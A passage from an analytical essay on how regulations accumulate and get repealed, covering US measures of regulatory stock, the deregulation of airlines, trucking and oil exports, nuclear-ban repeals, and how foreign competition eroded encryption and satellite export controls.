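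The unit of measurement became obsolete as well. A government-commissioned study concluded in 1995 that theoretical operations per second had become a poor guide, partly because of new kinds of computers and new uses for them, but the government did not replace the measure until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula failed to separate specialised supercomputers from clusters of cheap, widely available processors. The bureau also found that, while raising the main limit, officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a threshold of 500 million operations used to decide which licence applications needed an extra procedure. Another threshold, for exports to a few countries under anti-terrorism rules, was still at about the level of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s. The bureau converted it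 to the new unit without raising it.

The main limit kept rising. It was 0.75 in the new unit in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70, after the United States and its partners in an export control agreement decided that new servers would soon exceed the old limit. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the increase only kept pace with the hardware. The law that Clinton had wanted to repeal twenty-two years earlier still required the bureau to send Congress a report 60 days before the limit could rise.

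## Measuring how regulation accumulates

Bardach and Kagan expected rules to accumulate because legislators add them after scandals and seldom remove them. The stock of American federal rules has grown for most of the past half-century. But the total can grow even while old rules are being removed, so its growth doesn't prove that rules last forever, as critics of regulation often claim it does. Their inference also depends on what they count.

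### Pages

The US government publishes its rules in two places. The Federal Register is a daily journal of new rules, proposals, notices and presidential documents, so its yearly page total measures a flow. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) collects the general and permanent rules in force, so its total measures a stock.

The Federal Register's page count is a poor measure even of the flow of new rules. In 1991, final rules filled only 16,792 of its 67,716 pages, and 9,743 pages were blank or skipped (Federal Register, 2024). Repeals also add pages, because an agency generally has to publish a new rule to cancel an old one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Federal regulation 1st quarter 2026 report* (2026) calls these "unrules", and a year with enough of them would look like a year of heavy regulation. Counting rules instead of pages doesn't solve the problem, because many rules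 are routine, such as yearly catch limits for particular fish (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026). Agencies also issue fewer rules than they used to, about 2,300 in 2025 compared with 4,500 a year in the late 1990s, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) suggests that individual rules may have become longer and more complex.

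The CFR is better for measuring accumulation. The figures below come from the Federal Register (2023), except the 2023 figure, which comes from the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026).

| Year | Pages in the CFR | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 54,834 | |
| 1980 | 102,195 | 86% |
| 1990 | 126,893 | 24% |
| 2000 | 138,049 | 9% |
| 2010 | 165,494 | 20% |
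| 2020 | 186,644 | 13% |
| 2023 | 190,260 | 2% |

The page count of the Code of Federal Regulations grew far more in the 1970s than in any decade since. It fell in nine of the 51 years from 1971 to 2021, most steeply in 1985, by 5.3%. But each page counts equally, whether it contains a ban on a product, a form for requesting documents, or a rule for a programme that Congress closed decades ago.

### Binding words

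RegData, a dataset that researchers built at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, counts legal commands instead of pages. It works in four steps:

1. Software divides the CFR into its "parts", each of which usually deals with one set of related issues.
2. It counts five terms in each part: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". Each occurrence is one restriction.
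3. It estimates how likely each part is to concern a given industry.
4. It multiplies the restrictions in each part by that likelihood and adds up the results for the industry.

Suppose one part of the Code of Federal Regulations contains 200 restrictions and has a 60% chance of concerning dentists, while another contains 1,000 and has a 5% chance. Dentists would be counted as facing 120 + 50 = 170 restrictions. The count for the whole code, without weighting by industry, rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, according to the White House, or 1.9% a year.

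Counting restrictive terms is better than counting pages, because some programmes run to hundreds of pages with few restrictions, as QuantGov, the project that maintains RegData, points out. But the count is still a crude measure of what rules do. "No person shall be required to obtain a permit" scores two, although it leaves people free. "The operator must keep the following records" scores one, even when a list of ten records follows. The main sentence of the ban on supersonic flight over land, which begins "No person may operate", contains none of the five terms RegData counts, so it adds nothing to the total, although the ban helped keep an industry from existing.

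The federal total also leaves out rules made elsewhere, including the hospital certificates and taxi medallions discussed earlier. Computing Research Association's *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) notes that firms and citizens also have to deal with state, local and contractual requirements, which often interact in confusing ways. The RegData method can cover some of these rules. By 2021 its makers had extended it to American states, and to Canada, Australia and their provinces and states, according to Route Fifty's *Analytics platform surfaces insights from regulatory documents* (2021).

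Regulation also accumulates outside the United States. In *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers*, Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn counted the rules in Dutch competition law from 1962 to 2010, separating those that came from the European Union from those made in the Netherlands. Both sets grew drastically. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2012) did a similar count of the EU's own competition rules in *The Ecology of EU Competition Law* and found growth beyond what outside pressures explained, which they attribute to a dynamic inside the body of rules itself. However, competition law is a small field, and it was almost new in Europe when their series began, so the number of rules could do little but grow.

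### Burdens

None of these counts measures how much work a rule causes, but spending on compliance staff gives some indication. During the first Trump administration, the White House's *Deregulation Can Increase Economic Growth* estimated that business spending on compliance officers' salaries had risen by 171% since 2000 after inflation, or 6.9% a year. At that rate the increase took about 15 years, during which the CFR grew by only 29%. Either rules had become much more demanding per page, or firms had given the title of compliance officer to people doing work that lawyers and managers used to do. The salaries also cover compliance with state rules and company policies. Even so, this measure comes closest to the size of the compliance constituency, because it counts people's income instead of text.

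The same document then made the convenient but unsupported assumption that all federal paperwork had grown in step with these salaries, which raised the estimated cost of that paperwork from 236 billion dollars in 2000 to 881 billion in 2015.

Cross-country indices are another way to measure regulation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sends governments a long questionnaire on matters such as licences, price controls and state ownership, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 6. Unlike a word count, such a score can show whether a rule keeps competitors out. However, it covers only what the questionnaire asks about, and officials may describe the law as written rather than as inspectors apply it. The average OECD score fell between 1998 and 2013, meaning that rules became friendlier to competition, while the American rulebook kept getting longer. The World Bank dropped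 its own index, *Doing Business*, in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered some countries' data.

Economists can make worse errors when they use country scores to estimate costs. *NAM's "Cost of Regulations" Estimate*, from the Economic Policy Institute, criticises a study by Mark and Nicole Crain that put the cost of American regulation at 2.1 trillion dollars a year. Three quarters of that total came from a statistical comparison of countries, which the institute calls "completely unconvincing". Countries with lighter regulation also differ in their courts, schools and taxes, and a few dozen countries are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of regulation. The White House still cites the Crains' figure of 13,000 dollars per employee.

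Newer tools are designed to identify what rules require instead of counting words in them. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) reports that a service called FRTracker extracted 319 obligations from one revised rule on methane. A language model could also compare each obligation with the one it replaced, which would help because a rule with 319 obligations may still be looser than its predecessor. It could also classify "No person may operate" as a prohibition. But researchers would have to check a sample by hand and run the same model over all fifty years of text, or a change of model might look like a change in the law. The text alone would still not show what a duty costs or whether anyone enforces it.

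### What accumulation costs

*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020), by the economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, gives the best-known estimate of regulation's effect on economic growth. In their model, firms grow by investing in better products and cheaper methods, and rules distort that investment. Because each year's improvements build on the last, the effect of a small distortion compounds over time. They fitted the model to RegData counts and economic data for 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, then used it to simulate an economy in which regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

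They concluded that the growth of federal rules had slowed the economy by 0.8 percentage points a year. The White House translates this into an economy nearly 25% larger by 2012, or 5.4 trillion dollars in 2024 prices. (Compounded over 32 years, 0.8 points a year would come to about 28%, so one of the figures is probably rounded.)

The estimate has several weaknesses. Something else may cause both more rules and less growth. The financial crash of 2008, for example, was responsible for much of both the shrinking of banks and the new rules Congress wrote for them. The simulated economy is also far outside the range of the data, so its estimated size depends heavily on the model being right. Finally, GDP leaves out most of the benefits that safety and environmental rules are meant to produce. If a rule prevents a thousand deaths among retired people, the model includes what firms spent to comply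 but hardly any of the benefit.

Research using the same word counts has also produced mixed results. The White House cites a study by Bailey and Thomas in which heavily regulated industries had fewer start-ups and slower job growth. The economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, neither known for favoring regulation, also used RegData and found that federal rules explained little or none of the long decline in American start-ups. Accumulated rules probably slow growth somewhat, but the figure of 0.8 points is much less certain.

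Even a perfect estimate of a rule's cost would not show whether the rule is entrenched. An expensive rule may be impossible to remove, but it also gives the people who pay for it more reason to organise against it.

### Why a growing stock is not entrenchment

The stock of rules changes according to simple arithmetic:

stock next year = stock now + additions − removals

Suppose a country starts with no rules, adopts 100 a year, and each year removes 5% of those in force. It has about 800 rules after ten years and 1,850 after fifty. The total grows every year, even though half of the rules adopted in any one year are gone within about 13.5 years (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). Growth slows as the total approaches 2,000, the level at which the 5% removed each year equals the 100 added.

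Net growth doesn't show how many rules were removed. If two countries start the year with 1,000 rules each, and one adopts 100 and removes 50 while the other adopts 50 and removes none, both end with 1,050. Likewise, growth of 1.9% a year in the American series could mean that agencies added 1.9% and removed nothing, or that they added 6.9% and removed 5%.

Studying only the current stock of rules also makes entrenchment look more common than it is. Suppose a country adopts 100 rules a year. Ten are entrenched and are never removed, while each of the other ninety has a 10% chance of removal every year. After fifty years the country has 500 entrenched rules and about 895 others. Entrenched rules make up 36% of those in force, though they were only a tenth of those adopted.

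The useful figure is a survival rate, the share of rules adopted in a given year that are still in force ten or thirty years later. A survival rate for only those rules whose original reason no longer applies would be even better, because the overall rate doesn't show which rules are removed. Suppose a country has 1,000 rules, 100 of them obsolete, and removes 50 rules, or 5%, in a year. It would remove about five obsolete rules if it chose at random, but 50 if it chose only obsolete ones.

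*The ecology of competition law*, a Belgian research project, found little quantitative work on how often rules are adopted, changed and repealed. One difficulty is deciding when a rule has ceased to exist. *Changing national rules*, a study of Dutch higher-education law from 1960 to 2004, describes amendment as more common than adoption or repeal, and a rule that parliament has amended nine times may share only its number with the original. Researchers would also have to judge when each rule's rationale lapsed, and people with a stake in the rule would dispute the date.

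Freitas-Groff estimated a survival rate of just under 80% after a century, but only for policies that voters adopted directly in referendums. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that, over an agency's first fifty years, its yearly risk of termination is highest at about five years. If rules followed the same pattern, a constant removal rate of 5% would be the wrong model, because a rule that survived its early years would be safer than a new one. But an agency's rules often stay in force after the agency is terminated, so this is only weak evidence about rules.

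### Ten out for each one in

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove ten regulations for every new one. That December the White House (2025) reported 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. It put the savings at $211.8 billion.

The ratio depends heavily on how officials counted. *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the final accounting by OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, explains that any final action that reduced costs counted as a removal. A new rule counted only if it both raised costs and was "significant", a legal category for the more important rules. An agency that dropped one small rule and adopted another of the same size would therefore be recorded as removing one rule and adding none.

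GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The other 428 were guidance, policy letters and internal papers, which new presidents routinely reverse. Most of the 218 deleted text that no longer had any effect. The agriculture department, for instance, took credit for cutting tobacco rules whose programmes Congress had ended more than twenty years earlier. The Treasury claimed 61% of the savings without repealing any rules, mainly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete, some of which explained provisions that Congress had repealed.

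We can learn little about entrenchment from these deletions. The tobacco rules stayed on the books for two decades after they had stopped binding anyone, and they were removed as soon as somebody reviewed them. Throughout those two decades, a RegData count would have included every "shall" in them.

In *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, McLaughlin (2026) compared the text of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) before and after the administration's first year. The CFR lost 611,419 words (0.57%) and 9,751 restrictions (0.87%). The cut in restrictions offsets about five and a half months of growth at the long-run rate of 1.9% a year. The CFR shrank much more between 1995 and 1997, when it lost 5.2% of its pages. McLaughlin and a colleague also classified 2,334 final rules by what they did and judged 481 of them deregulatory. Of these, 128 only delayed a requirement, which leaves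 it in the stock of regulation.

A halt to growth is still a change from the usual trend. One year is a short time, since the White House says repealing a rule through the normal procedure takes 18 months on average. Congress can move faster, and had cancelled 22 rules under the Congressional Review Act by mid-December 2025. But that act applies only to recently issued rules, which have had little time to acquire defenders.

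The flow of new regulation fell much more than the stock of existing regulation. The Federal Register shrank from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025. Part of this drop is normal when a new president takes over, because presidents hurry out rules in their last year and their successors start slowly. The total also fell by 36% in 2017, to 61,950 pages, according to the Federal Register (2024). Adding fewer rules will slow accumulation while the decline lasts, but it won't remove existing rules.

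Comparing similar kinds of action, the 2026 counts fall well short of ten deregulatory actions for each regulatory one. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 significant regulatory ones by 30 June. Among completed rules with effects of at least 100 million dollars a year, 25 were deregulatory and 12 were regulatory. Smaller repeals and withdrawn guidance could still nominally make up the difference. The institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026) noted that by the end of June the White House was announcing individual repeals and total savings instead of the ratio.

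Agencies now claim much larger savings. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) puts them at about $1.1 trillion for the fiscal year by July, much of it from a single rulemaking. If that figure is even roughly right, one repeal may have mattered more than all 646 actions counted in the 129-to-1 ratio.

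## When restrictions are repealed

The agriculture department's defunct tobacco rules were easy to remove because nobody fought to keep them. The repeal of a rule that still makes money for organised defenders is a harder test for theories of entrenchment. Between 1977 and 1980, the US Congress freed air cargo, passenger airlines, railroads and trucking from most controls on prices and entry, although most airlines and truckers had opposed the change. Such repeals should almost never happen if officials, suppliers and incumbents are as powerful as those theories imply.

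### How airline and trucking regulation ended

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois, 2021) describes how airlines, unable to compete on price, competed on service. They bought the newest jets, put piano lounges in some of them, and ran so many flights that the average plane was half empty. According to *Economic Regulation* (Joskow, Noll and colleagues, 1994), the board refused even to hear applications for new routes from 1970 to 1974.

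In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy hired a law professor, Stephen Breyer, to investigate the board, and then held well-publicised hearings. The board and the airlines struggled most to explain why flights within California or Texas, which the CAB did not regulate, cost much less than interstate flights of the same length. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed reformers to the board, including the economist Alfred Kahn as its chairman, and these appointees began loosening the controls themselves. In October 1978 Carter signed a law that phased out the controls and required the CAB to close by 1985.

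Truckers had more to lose, because a carrier needed a licence from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for each route, and in the mid-1970s a licence was worth about half a million dollars in 1982 prices. Their lobbying had helped to defeat the White House's freight reform in 1971. Peltzman recalls in ProMarket that Gerald Ford, then the leader of the House Republicans, told the committee to drop it. Four years later, as president, Ford told his advisers that he wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months. By then inflation had accelerated, so falling freight prices would be politically valuable, and the government was paying for the losses of bankrupt railroads.

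Ford and Carter also appointed reformers to the ICC, which began loosening the rules on its own. Until then, the truckers' allies in Congress had only needed to block bills. Now they had to pass one to stop the commission, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did not deregulate enough. He signed the Motor Carrier Act in July 1980. The number of licensed carriers rose from 17,000 that year to more than 40,000 in 1990, and the market value of a licence fell to nothing. Licence owners lost, although they were in Tullock's transitional gains trap and had fought deregulation as he would have expected.

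The agencies lasted longer than most of the controls they had enforced. The CAB still had 753 staff in 1980 and closed at the end of 1984. The ICC's staff fell from 1,940 in 1980 to 661 in 1990, and by the time Congress abolished it in 1995, truckers no longer had valuable licences to defend. Its successor kept the power to regulate rates on rail routes where shippers had little choice of carrier. These routes carried about 40% of rail traffic.

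### Waste, rents and ideas

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, offers an explanation based on deadweight cost, a loss to one group that is nobody else's gain. He argued that higher deadweight costs discourage the groups that benefit from a policy and encourage those that pay for it.

Suppose trucking licences cost shippers $100 million a year. Truckers keep $80 million of that as profit, and the other $20 million pays for trucks to drive home empty. The truckers are better organised, so they can turn 90% of their stake into political pressure, while the shippers can turn only 60% of theirs. The truckers win by $72 million to $60 million, and the licences stay. If fuel prices then rise, so that shippers lose $130 million and truckers keep only $60 million, the shippers win by $78 million to $54 million and the licences are repealed, even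 though the shippers are no better organised than before.

This fits trucking fairly well, because ICC rules did force many trucks to return empty, and oil prices were rising fast when Congress acted. Carter complained about the wasted diesel. Pressure from the other side is harder to find. Joskow and colleagues found that no organised interest wanted airline deregulation until it was almost certain to happen. Passengers may have mattered as voters, but they did not outlobby the airlines.

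Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, looked at the incumbents' side. In most cases, he argued, regulation had stopped giving producers rents, so they stopped supporting it. That is how Moot (2004), in *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring*, summarises his view. The theory does better in some industries than in others:

| Industry and year of repeal | Incumbents' gains from the rules | Incumbents' position | Fit |
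|---|---|---|---|
| Air cargo, 1977 | Rules were costing Federal Express about $12 million a year | Cargo airlines supported repeal | Good |
| Passenger airlines, 1978 | Mostly spent on service | Most opposed repeal at first | Partial |
| Railroads, 1980 | Gone; the largest railroad went bankrupt in 1970 | They had wanted looser rules since the 1950s | Good |
| Trucking, 1980 | Large, judging by licence prices | Truckers and their union fought repeal | Poor |

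Air cargo is the clearest case. The Civil Aeronautics Board had refused to let Federal Express fly larger jets, so the company flew several small ones together on the same route. *Deregulating Transportation*, a 1978 article in the magazine *Regulation*, reports that all the firms mainly engaged in air freight supported the deregulation bill, while the major airlines opposed it only mildly.

Banking is another example. The government limited the interest that banks could pay, so savers moved their money into funds that the limits did not cover. Peltzman, in *Regulatory Change Then and Now*, calls this obsolescence, meaning that technology or market forces have made the old arrangement much more expensive to enforce.

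Economists disagree about whether public choice explains the deregulation of passenger airlines. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, a book chapter on the same reforms, concludes that it explains the deregulation of air cargo and railroads, but not of passenger airlines or trucking. McDonnell points out in *What caused airline deregulation* that by the early 1970s interstate airlines were earning less than manufacturers. The board responded by trying to suppress competition in service, and even regulated how much meat an airline could put in a sandwich. This made the protection of airlines look ridiculous and gave politicians a reason to intervene. Peltzman's theory would suggest that low profits made the airlines welcome repeal, but most of them did not.

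The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that ideas and leadership had overcome organised interests. Economists had shown that the rules raised prices, and reformers in Congress and the agencies used this research to defeat the industries' lobbyists. Trucking is their best example because truckers still had a great deal to lose from deregulation.

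Ideas alone do not explain the timing, though. Economists published critical studies of truck and rail regulation in 1959 and of airline regulation in 1962, more than fifteen years before the main reforms. They also recommended freer markets in farming, trade and medical care, with much less success. Joskow and his co-authors discuss one possible explanation, the garbage can model, in which experts keep producing solutions and politicians ignore them until a crisis, when they adopt whatever is available. In the 1970s the crisis was high inflation combined with a weak economy. Economic regulation could not have caused it, but repealing regulations was one thing politicians could do about prices. However, the model fits almost any reform after the fact, because every policy starts as someone's idea.

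Ford's change of mind is useful evidence because he faced much the same lobby in 1971 and 1975. The economists' case against the rules was already familiar in 1971, and truckers still had a lot to lose in 1975. Ford held a different office by then, but lower prices had also become more politically valuable. Ideas probably determined what reformers proposed, and inflation made leaders willing to oppose the truckers.

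Electricity provides a later test. In the 1990s, states still let local monopolies charge enough to recover the cost of expensive power plants, although new gas-fired plants could produce power much more cheaply. Twenty-four states passed laws to let customers choose a supplier. Most utilities opposed the change at first because they stood to lose heavily on their old plants. By 2001, the states had agreed to cover much of that loss, and utilities had come to support the reform. But California had just suffered soaring prices, blackouts and the bankruptcy of its largest utility. No state passed such a law after 2000, and eight delayed, suspended or repealed theirs.

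The utilities therefore could not stop the reform when they opposed it or spread it when they supported it. Moot, a lawyer who represented utilities, attributes both results to how visible the savings were to voters. In the 1990s politicians could promise an immediate price cut. By 2001 the gap between regulated and market prices had nearly disappeared in most regions, and California's electricity crisis was widely known. Moot's explanation is a problem for any theory based only on producers' profits, but it fits Downs's rational ignorance well, since even voters who ignore electricity rules will notice a large difference in their bills.

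### The ban on exporting crude oil

In December 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress told the president to ban most exports of American crude oil. The ban was meant to protect supplies at home. It also supported price controls, since producers would otherwise have sold their oil abroad for more than the controlled price. The price controls ended in 1981, which removed part of the reason for the ban, but the ban lasted another 34 years.

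For most of that time, hardly anyone minded the export restrictions, because American oil production was falling, domestic refiners wanted all the oil, and few producers had a reason to export. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale. Production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 9 million in 2015, and much of the new oil was too light for refineries built to process heavier crude.

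The ban on crude oil exports now transferred money from producers to refiners. It did not cover petrol or diesel, so a refiner could buy crude at the American price and sell fuel at the world price. In 2011 and 2012 the main American crude averaged over $15 a barrel less than the main international one. A shortage of pipelines caused much of this gap, so the gap overstates what the ban was worth to refiners. Four independent refining companies formed a coalition to keep the ban, while oil producers campaigned against it.

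In October 2015 the House voted 261 to 159 to lift the ban, but President Obama threatened a veto. Two months later, negotiators put repeal into a large spending bill needed to keep the government running. In return, Democrats got a five-year extension of tax credits for wind and solar power, and independent refiners got a tax break to help with their transport costs. Obama signed the bill on 18 December.

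Each explanation fits part of this story. Shale made the ban more wasteful and gave producers a reason to organise, as Becker's theory requires. By 2015 the average price gap had shrunk to less than $4, so refiners had less to defend, which fits Peltzman's theory. But repeal also depended on concessions to people who had no stake in the ban itself. Supporters of wind power did not want to export oil, but they accepted exports in return for something they wanted more.

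The ban's forty-year duration overstates how entrenched it was. For about three decades it restricted little that anyone wanted to do. Once it began to matter, producers got it repealed in only about five years.

### Bans on new nuclear plants

Several American states and European countries have recently repealed bans on building nuclear power plants, or rules that were nearly as strict:

| Place | Adopted | Lifted | Years | What prompted repeal |
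|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1984 | 2016 | 32 | Pressure to cut carbon emissions |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 | The decline of coal |
| Montana (required a public vote) | 1978 | 2021 | 43 | Closure of coal-fired units |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 | The decline of coal and interest in small reactors |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2023, for small reactors | 36 | Climate targets and demand for power |
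| Serbia | 1989 | 2024 | 35 | Plans to replace coal |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025 | 22 | The gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

The usual reason for the American bans was nuclear waste. Wisconsin, Kentucky, West Virginia and Illinois allowed new plants only if there was an approved way to dispose of spent fuel. The federal government still has no permanent disposal site, but legislators repealed these rules because they had come to worry more about carbon emissions, lost coal jobs or the electricity supply than about waste.

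In Kentucky and West Virginia the bans had also protected coal from a competitor. Coal production in both states had fallen steeply by the time of repeal, so the industry had less to protect and less political influence. This fits Peltzman's account, though mining towns also wanted new employers.

Illinois lifted its ban on new nuclear reactors in stages. The governor vetoed a broad bill in August 2023 and four months later signed a narrower one that allowed only small reactors. In October 2025 the legislature voted to allow large ones too. Belgium had repeatedly extended the lives of old reactors before its parliament voted by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to abandon its nuclear phase-out and allow new plants.

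These repeals were easier than the trucking reform because they took little away from anyone immediately. None of the seven places had a commercial reactor under construction when it lifted its ban, and a company would still need a licence to build one, so opponents could let the repeal pass and fight any proposed plant later.

### How rare is repeal?

Occupational licences show how unusual the trucking case was. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons searched for American states that had stopped licensing an occupation, and found only eight cases in about forty years. In one of them, Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 but started again in 2013. If the average state licensed 100 occupations, there would be 5,000 state licensing requirements, and eight repeals in forty years would mean an annual repeal rate of about one in 25,000.

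The number of repealed licences does not measure the rate of entrenchment, because many licences, such as those for surgeons, still have a rationale. However, the number is so low that it probably leaves out some licences that had become pointless, especially as many states set up sunset reviews in the same period to find them.

*Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) uses newspaper coverage and party platforms to identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress. Only the campaign against Prohibition, the national ban on making and selling alcohol, fully succeeded. Labour unions and their allies failed to remove a clause of a 1947 law that lets states limit union power, and Republicans failed in 2017 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

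Prohibition was the only one of the three written into the Constitution. Repeal required the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, yet it came in 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban took effect. Public support had collapsed, and the Depression had made legal jobs and alcohol taxes more attractive. Bootleggers still profited from the ban but could hardly defend it in public. The supermajority requirement protected Prohibition much less than divided public opinion protected the other two laws.

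Mayhew and Yan's one success in three can't be used as a repeal rate for statutes in general, because they chose unusually intense conflicts and none of the three began with general agreement that a law had become pointless. A count of formal repeals might also omit the Motor Carrier Act, which transformed trucking but left the ICC with legal authority over prices and entry.

Deregulation also comes in waves. Van Doren and Firey (2017), the editors of Regulation, list seven deregulatory statutes from 1976 to 1984 but find no major deregulation in the sixteen years before they wrote. The end of the oil export ban during those sixteen years arguably counts, though one more case would not change the pattern. Airlines, railroads and trucking are therefore not three independent tests, because the same presidents, senator and inflation were involved in all of them.

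### What the repeals have in common

In most of these cases, leaders wanted repeal to solve some other problem. They presented transport deregulation as a way to fight inflation, and nuclear power as a way to cut emissions or replace coal. The loss of a restriction's original rationale is a poor guide to when repeal will happen. Congress had brought trucking under federal control in 1935, when the Depression made price-cutting look dangerous, and that worry was decades out of date by 1980. The nuclear bans, by contrast, ended while the waste problem was still unsolved.

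Reformers also avoided the settings where defenders of the restrictions were strongest. Kennedy held his hearings in a judiciary subcommittee instead of the committee that normally handled transport. Presidents used appointments to start deregulation before Congress had voted. Negotiators on oil exports put the repeal in a spending bill that neither party could easily reject.

Repeal was easier when a restriction's defenders were weak, divided or open to a bargain. The railroads were going bankrupt, the coal industry was shrinking, and refiners accepted a tax break. Tennessee's hospitals were divided when the state voted to end most of its certificate-of-need rules for them. But the truckers were none of these, and the restrictions they defended were still repealed, so repeal does not require a weakened defence.

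All of these conditions come from studying repeals, which can make common circumstances look decisive. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 restrictions have a prominent critic in Congress, and legislators repeal ten of those 200 and none of the other 800. Every repealed restriction had a prominent critic, but so did 190 that survived. Researchers therefore also need to study restrictions that survived. The Jones Act of 1920, for example, reserves shipping between American ports for vessels built in the United States and owned and mostly crewed by Americans. Economists had criticised it too, and it raised freight costs during the inflation of the 1970s, but it is still in force.

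## International competition and the life of a restriction

The Jones Act may have lasted partly because it keeps foreign competitors out of the market it regulates. A Korean shipyard can build a cargo vessel for a fraction of the American price, but the law bars that vessel from carrying freight from Houston to New York, so American shipowners lose no business to it. Few restrictions shut out foreign competition this way. If a country forbids or burdens something that people in other countries are free to do, customers, investors and skilled workers can go to those countries instead.

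### How foreign rivals undo a rule

Suppose a country licenses makers of laboratory robots. A robot costs $92,000 to build and $8,000 to certify, and because licences are scarce the makers can charge $120,000. They earn a rent of $20,000 on each sale, so they defend the rule. Then a foreign company that needs no certificate starts selling robots for $95,000. At that price the licensed makers lose $5,000 on every robot, but without certification they would make $3,000, so they now have a reason to attack the rule.

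Domestic robot makers could instead ask the government to require the same certification for imported robots. That would protect their sales at home but not abroad, because the government cannot make Brazilian laboratories buy certified robots. Foreign competition therefore threatens a restriction most when the firms that obey it depend on exports.

A foreign rival also makes the cost of a rule easier to see, as cheap flights within California did for airline regulation. Foreign competition can also turn national security into an argument against a restriction. While a country is ahead, officials can say that the restriction keeps a dangerous technology from its enemies, but once other countries catch up, manufacturers can say that it makes the country depend on foreigners.

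Competition puts pressure on a rule whether or not its rationale still holds. The robots may be as dangerous as ever, and the uncertified foreign ones may be more dangerous.

### How large markets spread their rules

Competition can also spread a restriction. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. Suppose a company sells 200,000 heart monitors a year in the European Union and 300,000 elsewhere, and a European safety standard adds $10 to the cost of each. Making a second, cheaper model for other countries would save $3 million a year, but running two production lines would cost $5 million, so the company builds every monitor to the European standard. If its own government has a similar rule, repealing it would save the company nothing, so it has little reason to ask for repeal.

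The effect depends on the rule applying to sales. A company can move its factory out of Europe, but it must still follow the rule to sell to Europe's 450 million customers. A European law on AI products can therefore apply to a model trained in Texas. Even so, Europe's worry about falling behind has contributed to its decision to loosen its AI Act. A law on sales has much less influence over a government that trains a model for its own army, or a company that uses one only for its own research.

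Rivalry also strengthens restrictions aimed at the rival. An American politician who wants to lift a burden on American chip makers can cite competition with China, but opponents of letting those companies sell their best chips to China will cite it too.

### Encryption

During the Cold War the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted foreigners to use encryption that it could break. From 1992 software companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40 bits allow about a trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. Browser makers produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version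 in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations.

Strong encryption was already available abroad. The export controls exempted printed books, so supporters of the American encryption program PGP published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages into a computer. In 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of which used strong encryption.

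The government retreated in steps. It moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. At the end of 1998 it freed most products with 56-bit keys, a few months after campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that could find such a key in less than three days. In January 2000 it let companies sell mass-market products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review.

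Foreign competition was only one of the pressures to relax the export controls on encryption. More than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax them, an appeals court panel had ruled that restricting the publication of encryption code violated free speech, and online shops needed secure payments. But foreign products weakened the main argument for the controls, since a foreign spy could buy strong encryption from a company outside the United States. They also strengthened the security argument for relaxing the controls. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, partly because it would protect American companies from spying.

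The government still worried that criminals and foreign armies could hide their messages, but export controls on encryption were no longer a good way to deal with this. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys that the controls had required for exported software in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

### Commercial satellites

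The controls on satellites lasted longer. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built communications satellites failed, and the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped investigate. Members of Congress concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. A law signed in October 1998 moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. American manufacturers then needed State Department approval even for technical discussions with a foreign customer or insurer.

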